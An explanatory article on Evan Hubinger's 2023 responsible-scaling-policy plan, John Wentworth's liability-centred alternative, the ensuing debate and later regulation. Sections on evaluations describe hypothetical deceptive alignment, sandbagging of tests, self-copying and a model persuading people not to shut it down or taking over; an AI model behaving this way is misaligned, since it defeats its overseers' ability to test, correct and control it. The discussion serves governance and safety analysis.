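# Evan Hubinger's 2023 plan for AI governance and John Wentworth's alternative

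## What Hubinger proposed in October 2023

In October 2023 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that companies building the most capable AI models publish the conditions under which they would stop making them more capable, and that governments then turn those conditions into law. Under his plan, once models could take control away from people, a company could make its models more capable only by showing that it understood them well enough to know whether anything was wrong with them.

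Hubinger published the plan, *RSPs are pauses done right*, on 14 October 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where many people who study the risks of advanced AI post. John Wentworth published *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* there on 8 December 2023, under the user name johnswentworth. Wentworth recommends making AI companies liable for the harm their models cause, and drafting legislation.

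Hubinger declared his conflict of interest in the post's first line. He was a research scientist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had helped draft the scaling policy that the company published a month earlier. His research there concerned "model organisms of misalignment", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how it happens. He now heads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing work, and his profile carries a notice that his posts do not represent the company's positions. The conflict still matters when reading the plan, because only Anthropic had already taken the plan's first step.

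### The debate in 2023

Companies improve AI models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power for training or finding methods that get more out of the same power. A prominent call to halt this was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols and submit to independent audits. The signatories did not specify a test for ending the pause, beyond asking for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

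A responsible scaling policy (RSP) starts from tests of what a model can do. The idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a group that checks models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a developer's statement of what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those protections improve. METR thinks a good RSP also sets out how the developer will catch early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can verify that it keeps its commitments. On 26 October 2023, after readers complained, METR edited the page to clarify that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs to replace regulation.

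When Hubinger wrote, Anthropic was the only company with such a policy. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2023). It covered only catastrophes, which the company defined as harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

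| Level | Models at this level | Main protections Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe: a chess program, a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, such as bioweapons information too unreliable to be useful; Anthropic put Claude 2 here | Regular tests for signs of ASL-3, security against opportunistic attackers, training to refuse harmful requests |
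| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks create, or a low level of autonomous ability | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; no deployment until expert testers have tried and failed to get catastrophic help |
| ASL-4 | No definition yet | A definition before Anthropic trains ASL-3 models |

Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay a release whenever it could scale faster than it could provide the protections for the relevant level. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The company has since replaced this text several times, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

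Hubinger's plan also depends on distinguishing capability evaluations from safety evaluations. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task, such as copying itself onto other computers, if it were trying to. A safety evaluation tests when, if ever, a model would actually try to do something, such as persuade people not to shut it down. Hubinger held that developers could already run capability evaluations reliably, with careful engineering and fine-tuning (extra training on the task), but nobody had a reliable method for safety evaluations.

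Fine-tuning pushes a model that hides an ability to do better at the task, but it leaves alone a model that merely acts as its developers wish, because that model already scores well. Hubinger was most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves different goals of its own. He had argued in March 2023, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, that such a model would find it hard to hide its abilities under fine-tuning but easy to look aligned. Watching its behaviour would therefore not show whether it was aligned, so he wanted evaluators to examine how well the developer understood the model and why it had turned out that way.

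### The five steps

Hubinger offered the following sequence as one way things could go well, not as a prediction or as the only route worth pursuing.

1. AI companies publish RSPs. Each commits to stop scaling when its models reach stated levels of capability and to resume only after meeting stated targets for safety, alignment or security. While models are weak, capability evaluations do almost all the work, since a model that could not take over even if it tried does not need a test of its intentions. Safety tests at this stage deal mostly with security and misuse. Every RSP also admits openly that nobody yet knows what measurement could show a model capable of takeover to be safe.

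2. Governments see the system working inside companies and use it as the basis for binding regulation.

3. Researchers find a way to test understanding. They do so before regulators have to write down exactly what a developer must prove about a model that might be able to take over, and by then they know how much understanding it would take to rule out deceptive alignment.

4. Governments write this test into their rules as a hard gate for any model with the potential for takeover.

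5. Companies begin to reach such models. A company that has made enough progress in mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, passes the test and carries on. Any other company has to stop scaling until it can pass, and it moves people and money from scaling to interpretability.

In this sequence, regulators need a way to check a company's understanding early, but companies need the understanding itself only when their models become dangerous enough. Hubinger's plan depended on solving an open research problem, how to do that check, and when readers pressed him in the comments he agreed that his sketch fails if nobody ever solves it. If the solution came late, regulators would face models capable of takeover with no agreed test, and would have to choose between a halt of unknown length and a weaker standard that companies could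 meet.

### Why he expected companies and governments to accept it

Hubinger objected that companies and governments did not know how to respond to pause advocacy. He thought that nobody really wanted a six-month pause, and that other calls for a pause were too vague to act on. He reasoned that people who want a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it and can campaign to have that condition put into RSPs, while people with no such condition want a permanent stop. He sympathised with wanting a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic for the time being, and argued that even a stop would most likely come about through RSPs whose thresholds were practically impossible to meet. He credited the campaigners with building public support for regulation, and wanted them to keep pressing both governments and companies, but with a more specific request.

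Hubinger also valued an RSP with admitted gaps as an early win. A year earlier, in *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022), he had argued against saving up influence for the moment that matters most. He drew on research about US presidents, which found that success in Congress brings further success and higher approval rather than using up a president's influence. People who see someone get things done expect that person to do so again, and go along more readily. The strategy, then, is to start with small agreements and work up. In a follow-up, *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, he proposed as a first agreement that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should commit to looking for evidence of deceptive alignment in their models.

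It is an open question how well a finding about presidents carries over to agreements between rival companies, and Hubinger did not try to answer it. He did add that influence grows only if the attempt succeeds, and that a failed attempt reduces it. This caveat matters for the later history of RSPs because, by the same reasoning, a company that publicly weakened its commitments would do damage beyond the loss of those particular commitments.

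Hubinger called voluntary commitments one of the most effective ways, historically, to shape regulation, though he cited no historical case. He imagined an industry in which 80% of the companies have accepted a safety standard and the other 20% are pushing ahead without it. He thought governments handle that situation well because the obvious remedy is to make the remaining companies do what most already do. METR gave a more practical version of the argument, in which companies learn through trial and error which tests to run and how often, and regulators can later borrow the procedures and hire the people who ran them. METR also expected outsiders to want stricter standards than developers set for themselves, so the law would not simply copy the company documents.

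RSPs restrict a model based on what it can do, and Hubinger expected this to widen support for them. Legislators can point to a specific harm the rule is meant to prevent. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can accept the rule because they expect it never to take effect. Supporters of open-source AI would face no restrictions on models below a capability threshold, though Hubinger would set that threshold lower than the one for closed models because misuse is a greater danger once anyone can download a model. He was not very concerned about which dangerous abilities to test, arguing that most of them should rise together. Evaluators could therefore focus on the ones policymakers find most alarming and check whether the correlation held.

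Hubinger also expected the timing to help. The strictest conditions apply only to future, more powerful models, and companies and governments give up possible future gains far more easily than gains they already have. This plausibly explains why a company would sign, but it also means that the promise becomes harder to keep as those models get closer.

Finally, Hubinger defended the gate itself, because he believed that safety required understanding and that the public would find the demand reasonable. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he observed that AI researchers had grown used to deploying powerful systems they did not understand, which few other industries would regard as normal. He added that the journalist Ezra Klein and the comedian John Oliver had both recently made this point to large audiences.

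### What he asked advocates to demand

Hubinger thought the plan could fail at any step and wanted public pressure at each one. He had heard encouraging signs from other companies but no other company had yet published an RSP. From companies, advocates should demand:

- an RSP from as many of them as possible;
- capability evaluations that use fine-tuning, for all models below the level where takeover becomes possible;
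- evidence that the company will run these evaluations properly and that nobody will sandbag them (deliberately produce a low result), for example a commitment to use an external auditor;
- an explicitly empty place where the safety evaluations for models capable of takeover will go.

They should demand that governments make RSPs mandatory for every AI company, with all the same properties and preferably stricter conditions. Once solid tests of understanding existed, governments should make those mandatory too. Hubinger was especially worried about this last demand, although he did not expect governments to be hard to persuade.

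Hubinger left a place in the plan empty for a test of understanding because he thought that any such test written in 2023 would be easy to game, and that a bad test in the rules could be worse than a visible gap. Anthropic had left a similar gap when it announced its own policy. The protections for ASL-4 were still unwritten, and might depend on unsolved research, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Hubinger's plan therefore lacked a usable condition for resuming work on the most dangerous models, which he had also found missing in calls for a pause. He answered that the gap would matter only above a certain level of capability, and that companies reaching that level would have to wait until someone filled it.

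### One developer's path through the plan

Suppose a developer with an ASL-2 model adopts Anthropic's 2023 policy unchanged and starts training a larger model. The policy requires it to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so a better method raises it even when the hardware stays the same. The developer must also test every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can make a model more capable without a new training run.

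Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. If Alder's current model counts as 1 unit and the real danger begins at 30, the warning level is 30 ÷ 6 = 5. Alder tests at 4 units and finds nothing. It tests again at 16 and gets the warning, with the model at about half the dangerous level.

The worst case for this scheme is a warning level just above 4, which the model passes immediately after a clean test. The danger then begins just above 24. Alder's next test, at 16, comes at two-thirds of that level, which leaves room for some further training while the evaluators finish their work. In general, the fraction of the dangerous level that a model can reach before its next test is at most the testing interval divided by the buffer, here 4/6. This holds only if ability rises fairly smoothly with effective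 compute. Hubinger addressed this concern in the comments on his post. He thought the method required only roughly continuous progress, and suggested strict limits on how far a company may scale beyond the last model that evaluators have found safe.

Alder tests the model's autonomous abilities with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to existing web software. The model has ten attempts at each task and passes if it succeeds at least once. The warning goes off when the model passes at least half of the tasks.

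If Alder already has the security that ASL-3 requires, it activates those measures and training continues. If not, training stops while staff study the result. If they conclude that the test was too cautious, Alder writes new tests and revises its policy before it resumes training. If they find that the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays suspended until the security is ready and, under a separate promise, Alder has defined ASL-4. If the model has already passed the threshold, Alder locks down the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and its executives decide whether to delete them.

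Suppose Alder's model is close to a threshold and the required security will take eight months to build. A rival with no RSP keeps training, so only Alder loses ground by being cautious, and its board can amend the policy. Under Hubinger's second step, the government makes Alder's thresholds binding on every developer, so the rival has to stop at the same point.

Some years later, Alder's capability evaluations show that its newest model might succeed if it tried to take over. The remaining question is whether it would try, which those evaluations can't answer. If research has gone as Hubinger hoped, the law now includes a test of understanding: Alder's researchers must explain what kind of model they have made and why they trust it, and the evaluators judge whether the explanation is good enough. Alder may train a larger model if it passes. Otherwise the halt continues, and Alder moves its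 engineers to interpretability, since no other work will get it permission to scale again.

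## The replies from pause advocates and John Wentworth's alternative

Most people who replied to Hubinger wanted stronger limits than any company had offered. Many agreed that a developer should stop when its model crosses a dangerous threshold, but they doubted that company policies would ever make developers stop. Some thought that praising the policies made a legally required stop less likely.

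### Objections in the comments

Hubinger had called the demand for a pause too vague to act on. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* found this odd, saying that a pause simply means companies stop building cutting-edge models. Under an RSP, companies stop later, if certain tests come out badly, and restart if others come out well, which seemed to the commenter only slightly less vague. Hubinger answered that nobody had a good idea of what should end a pause, and repeated that nobody would defend the six-month halt.

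Another commenter defended a halt to scaling. Asked when it would end, the commenter conceded that a worked-out condition might look a lot like an RSP, but wanted scaling to stop until internationally accepted RSPs were in place. The commenter thought the next models were unlikely to threaten human survival, but could not put the chance below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power, and 1% of the world's population is 80 million people. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation posed a substantial risk. If it did, he thought it was mostly too late anyway, because no government had rules that could deal with it.

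The two sides roughly agreed on what should end a pause, but disagreed about what companies may do until someone can meet that condition. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Hubinger's post, Anthony Aguirre objected to any presumption that a pause will be temporary. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. He argued that researchers may reach a point where they do not know how to make the next generation of models safe, and that doing so may not even be possible. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume, under the same competitive pressure that made it scale. Aguirre therefore wanted companies to prove to an outside body that scaling is safe before they continue. Hubinger's plan ends with a similar requirement, but companies would keep scaling during the years before governments impose it.

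One commenter wrote that an openly weak policy would do less harm than one that looked adequate to governments but wasn't. Regulators are used to industries where the best available tests are good enough, because people who can build a product usually understand it. AI developers can build models they do not understand, so a regulator who asks only for the best current tests may approve a dangerous model. Hubinger said he shared this worry and had written the post partly to bring more public scrutiny to RSPs. He was less worried about capability evaluations, which he considered mostly solved in theory.

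David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, strongly disagreed. People keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, such as asking them to reason step by step, and nobody can predict when they will find the next one. A model connected to other software may also do things it can't do alone. A developer testing a model before release therefore has to anticipate what all its later users will find ways to make it do.

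Hubinger conceded that his original claim was probably too strong. He still thought the problem was manageable, because such techniques had so far added little compared with scaling. Evaluators could also test a model directly for the abilities these techniques rely on, such as correcting its own errors. Once a model passed a set threshold, the company could keep it for internal research or share it with a few partners whose software it had tested. That would limit what the public could do with the model, but would not help if the model was already dangerous inside the company.

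Another long comment criticised how RSPs were publicised. The commenter had hoped RSPs would name particular tests and the scores at which scaling would stop, but found promises to improve security and work out the rest later. The commenter did not blame Anthropic or ARC Evals (now METR) for failing to solve a hard problem, but thought their announcements would give policymakers too favourable an impression. The commenter also argued that the announcements made a moratorium sound unrealistic, and that a policy becomes less realistic when influential organisations keep calling it unrealistic.

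Some evidence supported this complaint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said on a podcast that month that the call to pause did not make much sense to him. Adam Scholl, another commenter, quoted him as saying that the company's policy slows it down only where there is a critical danger. ARC Evals originally opened its page by calling RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward", and the LessWrong copy, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, still opens that way. METR later replaced the page's opening with its warning about voluntary commitments. Hubinger replied that he was deliberately describing how things could go well, and was happy to see people push for stronger measures. He agreed with the original commenter's preferred message that a moratorium or a licensing regime would be great and that RSPs might help in the meantime.

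In the LessWrong comments, Joe Collman wanted each company to publish one policy it would follow alone, a stricter one it would follow if other companies agreed to do the same, and a third for an international agreement. Readers could then see how much of a policy's weakness came from competition and how much from the company's own view of the risk. Collman thought a company had got something wrong if its policy for acting alone was identical to its policy for an international agreement.

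Hubinger, who noted that he was not a lawyer, believed that antitrust law made this impossible unless the White House created an exemption. Another commenter suggested that companies go ahead anyway and fight any enforcement in court. Hubinger's antitrust objection applies much better to agreements between competitors than to the rest of the proposal, because a company that tells legislators which rules it would accept has not made an agreement with a rival.

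### Criticism from outside the thread

Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI in European and international standards bodies, argued that RSPs fell short of ordinary risk management. He compared them with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk. An organisation following such a standard first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then searches systematically for ways things could go wrong, estimates how likely and severe they are, and reduces the risk until it falls below the limit.

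An RSP starts from a model's abilities and doesn't state what probability of disaster is acceptable. Campos gave "a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity" as an example of such a limit. A policy might treat a model as too dangerous if it would let most people with a life-sciences degree make a bioweapon. Without a stated limit, nobody can say whether a model that would let only 10% of them do so is acceptable. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, requires reactor designs to limit core damage to at most once in 10,000 years.

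Such a figure is much harder to calculate for AI than for nuclear reactors, which engineers understand far better. Campos replied that the nuclear industry also lacked failure data in the 1970s, and that attempting the calculation helped make it more careful. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew about models at ASL-3 in Anthropic's policy. Several put the chance that such a model would cause human extinction above 1% a year, and some went as high as 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence of the true risk, but a company that had stated its limit could at least have said whether 1% was too high. Campos wanted an independent body to choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts to assess ASL-3 models and publish its method.

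He also criticized the exception that lets a company continue when a less careful rival is racing ahead. Every developer thinks it is one of the responsible ones, so each can use the exception. Campos acknowledged that Anthropic's version was narrower than the one ARC Evals had proposed.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe made the more personal accusation that many people in AI safety were lying. They wrote that these people privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should already have stopped, but were much louder in public about supporting RSPs. They called this one of the biggest obstacles to their own campaigning. Outsiders can't check what people privately believe, and Hubinger doesn't fit the charge well, because he wrote in his comments that he favoured pausing or stopping AI development and thought RSPs were the best way to do it.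 But a legislator who read his post without the comments would have learned that he thought a complete stop was unrealistic for now.

Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that ARC Evals was then part of, defended RSPs as a step towards regulation. He expected outsiders to compare the companies' policies, ask who was verifying them, and use the gaps to press companies and build support for government action. If alignment turned out to be extremely difficult, very good RSPs would in effect require a long pause.

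Christiano guessed that very good RSPs, if implemented very well, could cut the risk about tenfold. His guess already allowed for the chance that a catastrophe would come before clear evidence of danger. Even with that evidence, he did not know whether a pause was feasible, though he thought good safety standards would make one much easier to get. His main worry was poor implementation, which is close to what the critics feared.

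### Wentworth's four projects

Hubinger told one critic that anyone who disliked his account of how things could go well should offer another. Wentworth's December 2023 post offers a different route, though it does not mention Hubinger. Wentworth did not work in governance and did not intend to, and he asked readers to pay more attention to his reasoning than to his specific suggestions. He wrote mainly about the United States.

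Wentworth would start with liability. He expected companies to respond to a failed safety test by holding meetings about safety and then fine-tuning the model until it passed, which would remove the warning without reliably removing the problem. He was most confident that they would then release the model anyway, under heavy pressure from their chief executives.

If lawsuits made a company pay for the harm that followed when it fine-tuned away a few warnings, the company would have a financial reason to build a process that can block a release. Wentworth wanted companies to get into the habit of blocking releases while the harms were still small, so that they would already have it when the models became dangerous. He did not expect courts to make companies insure against human extinction.

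Wentworth's evidence came from Jason Crawford's essay *How Factories Were Made Safe*. In the nineteenth century, American workers mostly bore the cost of their own injuries. Later laws made employers pay a fixed amount for each kind of injury, whoever was at fault, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. Employers added safety devices to machines and made workers use them, and accidents fell. But factory injuries are frequent, and a firm can pay for one and learn from it, while a company may not be able to learn from an AI catastrophe in the same way.

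Courts, regulators or legislators could each establish liability. Wentworth preferred to begin with courts, because any of these routes would need an organisation that finds people with claims and gives them lawyers. It could also look for good test cases and friendly jurisdictions, or subsidise an existing law firm to do so. He suggested, with low confidence, three early cases:

- a class action for people harmed by a language model's false statements;
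- a suit by a celebrity or politician against the company whose model produced many deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of them;
- a suit by organisations whose employees or contractors had used a language model to fake reports.

In the second and third cases, somebody has plainly misused the model, so the company can try to blame that person. Wentworth thought winning these cases would therefore set a stronger precedent, and would push companies to guard against misuse.

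For the second project, he would read every proposed US federal rule that touched on AI, chips or cloud computing, and submit comments. He would work out what officials wanted each rule to achieve, look for loopholes that companies would exploit, and suggest wording to close them. He would not try to persuade officials that AI might cause extinction. He favoured rules with real force that applied to the most advanced general models, but was unsure whether to try to make AI chips scarcer.

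Wentworth had learned from a dispute over portable air conditioners that weak spots in a rule can be easy to find. Manufacturers of single-hose models said that a proposed efficiency measure would ruin their sales. The US Department of Energy then gave 80% of the weight to a test in which the outside air was only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer than the room, which made those models look much better. The department itself pointed out the change in its explanation of the rule. Wentworth suggested finding similar concessions to AI companies and explaining them to the public, since regulators dislike even minor embarrassment. He admitted that regulators might respond by hiding the concessions better.

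The third project involves intelligence agencies and the agencies that protect nuclear secrets. Wentworth thought them unusually well equipped to prevent people from building dangerous AI. They also have their own reason to care, because language models can piece together secrets from information scattered across the internet. He did not know how to make use of this, and his first step would be to talk to people who understood the agencies.

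Wentworth would leave ambitious legislation until last because he thought it was the most complex work. He treated public opinion as a resource that advocates use up when they ask legislators to defy technology companies. Surveys add to it by showing politicians that voters are afraid of advanced AI. But he expected the main shortage to be of workable drafts. Someone has to find out which officials must do what, write language that makes them do it, and work out how companies will respond. He thought this mattered more than choosing early between a licensing system and a moratorium. If voters then demanded action, congressional offices would look for a finished bill.

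### Who should pay for a deepfake?

The liability proposal drew the most criticism. A commenter called Dweomite compared the deepfake and fake-report cases to making Adobe liable when teenagers use Photoshop to forge driving licences. Dweomite thought this would probably make all legal image editors terrible. Another comment gave the analogy of a car manufacturer, which should pay if a badly made battery catches fire and kills the driver, but not if someone drives drunk into a tree at 70 miles an hour.

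Wentworth replied that liability differs from a ban because a company whose AI product does far more good than harm can compensate the people it harms and still make money. If it can't afford to, perhaps the product should not be on sale. He developed this argument two days later in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023). He argued that among millions of users, some will always be careless or malicious, whatever the legal penalties, so he would usually put the cost on the designer, who can make misuse harder.

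A car maker under this rule would in effect insure every driver, include the cost in the price of its cars, and have a strong reason to invent better safety equipment. An AI company might license celebrities' faces, cut off the worst users, and make its safeguards harder to bypass. Wentworth opposed punitive damages (payments beyond the harm done) because they can turn a cost the company could bear into a ban.

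A commenter replied that sellers capture only part of the value their products create. Suppose an image generator made by Alder, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, produces $100 million a year in benefits and $40 million in deepfake damage. Alder receives $20 million of the benefits, and its users get the rest. Society is $60 million better off, but if Alder has to pay for all the damage, it loses $20 million and may withdraw the product. It could raise its prices, as Wentworth suggested, but some harmless users would then leave, and the damage might not fall in proportion. The commenter gave the example of making aircraft manufacturers pay for terrorism, which would raise fares and reduce flying without reducing the number of terrorists.

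This weakens Wentworth's claim that good products will always survive, but it does not show that victims should bear the cost instead. How serious the problem is depends on figures that nobody in the exchange had for AI.

Another commenter distinguished carelessness from malice. A designer can prevent a common mistake once for everybody, but a malicious user will look for a way around each new safeguard. In response, Wentworth adjusted his proposal so that the manufacturer would still pay the victim but could then sue anyone who had caused the harm deliberately. The manufacturer would cover whatever that person could not pay, which would give it a reason to check its customers.

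The most important objection for catastrophic risk is that a court can act only if someone is left to sue and the company can pay. A commenter on the follow-up post said liability could not deal with extinction, or even with ten million deaths. Wentworth agreed that companies would have far too little incentive to prevent such events, but thought they would at least have safety processes with some force.

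His case therefore depends on whether habits learned from small lawsuits carry over. A commenter on the original post doubted this, arguing that people in the discussion mostly feared AI agents causing harm on their own, and that suing companies over users' misuse would do little about that. A company that built a filter to block celebrity deepfakes, for instance, would satisfy a court without learning anything about such agents. For Wentworth's argument to work, the company must learn the more general lesson that it loses money when it releases models that have failed their tests.

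### How RSPs could affect lawsuits

One commenter suggested that Wentworth's approach could make RSPs more useful. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took as much care as a reasonable company would have. If one or a few leading developers follow strong RSPs, a plaintiff can point to them as evidence of what is reasonable. Lawyers at other companies would anticipate this and press their employers to match the best practice in the industry. Lawfare, a US legal publication, supports the premise, saying that negligence law already covers the developers of the most advanced models and that industry standards can strongly influence courts.

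The same effect can protect companies. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer that does all the standard testing is unlikely to be liable if someone bypasses its safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. A weak RSP that most of the industry copied could therefore become a defence. Judges do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In 1932 an American court found against a tugboat owner whose boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. Wentworth would have preferred strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. That would remove the defence, but plaintiffs would then not need to show that a rival's RSP was better.

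### Where the two plans part

Hubinger and Wentworth both wanted binding law and public pressure, and Hubinger elsewhere called liability for AI harms a good intervention. They disagreed about what company commitments could achieve. Hubinger's plan depended on them working well enough for governments to copy, while Wentworth called them "nice-to-have" and saw no plausible way for them to remove the main obstacles to human survival.

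Wentworth had been slightly more hopeful before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Wentworth concluded from this that rules inside a company would not stop it from building or releasing a dangerous model. He said he would become somewhat more hopeful again if OpenAI ended up with a board that sometimes said no and got its way, at real cost to the business.

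The two plans also rely on different evidence. Hubinger's final gate requires a test of whether developers understand a model, and the test has to work before that model can cause a catastrophe. Wentworth's lawsuits could start with the models of 2023 without such a test, because a court can examine harm that has already happened. But only new legislation could make a company prove anything before its first catastrophe, and Wentworth left open what that legislation should require.

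## Whether company commitments became binding rules

The first step of Hubinger's plan happened quickly, with most leading developers publishing scaling policies within about sixteen months. The second step has happened only in part. California and the European Union now regulate how developers manage severe risks, and New York is about to, but the two American laws do not require a developer to stop when its model fails a test.

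### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, two months after Hubinger's post, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published policies in 2025, and by the end of that year METR had counted twelve companies with such a policy.

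The policies had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the ASL-3 threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. Hubinger had hoped the system would work this way, although the protections were ready and the policy caused no long delay.

Some companies also allowed themselves exceptions to their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause letting it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Campos had warned in 2023 that every developer could use such an exception.

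### What Anthropic kept and dropped

Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, published in February 2026, dropped the original promise to pause whenever the company could not provide the required protections. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued.

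Anthropic kept its capability tests and existing protections. It added regular public reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and a published list of safety goals.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Collman asked for roughly this in 2023, and Hubinger replied that antitrust law made it impossible. Readers can now see that Anthropic thinks the situation calls for stronger measures than it will take by itself.

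Anthropic credited RSPs with helping to shape the laws in California, New York and Europe. In the LessWrong discussion of version 3, one commenter rejected that measure of success and wanted to judge a policy by how much it slows the growth of AI capabilities now and how well it prepares governments to slow it later. Data-centre moratoriums, taxes on AI chips and direct liability would meet that standard. The commenter also thought that people working on AI policy had spent 2024 and 2025 on model tests and companies' internal rules when they should have been telling policymakers directly about the risk of extinction.

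That is a stricter test than Hubinger set for his second step. But he expected the regulation to include the commitment to stop, and without that commitment the laws do not slow anyone down.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already judged in early 2025 that Hubinger's plan looked worse in hindsight. Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the plan's second step. This is true, so one company's retreat does not refute the plan. But the plan depended on governments acting before competition weakened the voluntary promises, and in Anthropic's case they did not.

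Wentworth had predicted that a company's internal rules would not stop it from releasing a dangerous model. The strongest evidence against him dates from April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected partners instead. This shows that a company can hold back a release to its own disadvantage, but Anthropic said that its RSP had not required the decision. It also kept using the model internally.

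### What the laws require

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Must a developer halt after a failed test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents | Only if its own framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Only if its own framework says so |
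| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks | Not automatically, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it manages the risk from using its models internally. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But a developer may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

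New York came closer to the rule Hubinger wanted. In June 2025, its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and made the law similar to California's.

The EU has gone furthest in making company commitments binding. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a code of practice, and those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable", though regulators can challenge it. Meta refused to sign. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model kept for a company's own research can fall outside it.

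### Congress and the courts

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

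Hubinger's plan put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the leaked bill would require the government to prove the danger in court.

The White House has meanwhile moved towards approving models before their release. One critic cited in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, argued that any administration could abuse this power, and that advance approval would slow releases and keep new companies out. The critic wanted Congress to pass a national framework instead. An approval system run at the president's discretion could stop a dangerous model, but it would not give developers the published thresholds that RSPs were supposed to provide.

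Lawsuits have changed some products. In November 2025, Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with them, after families sued it over harm to their children. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after it was sued by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide. These cases support Wentworth's claim that liability makes companies pay attention. But neither company is known to have held back a new model because of a lawsuit, which is what Wentworth wanted companies to learn to do.

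### Hubinger's compute-share proposal

By summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated AI development. Amodei's name appeared on it soon after publication, according to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, and OpenAI's corporate account appeared to endorse it. The word "pacing" was popular partly because it was vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what it meant or how anyone would carry it out. Hubinger had made a similar complaint about calls for a pause.

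Hubinger proposed a law requiring each developer to devote at least a fixed share of its computing power to giving outside safety organisations the use of its models and to internal safety research that it publishes in full.

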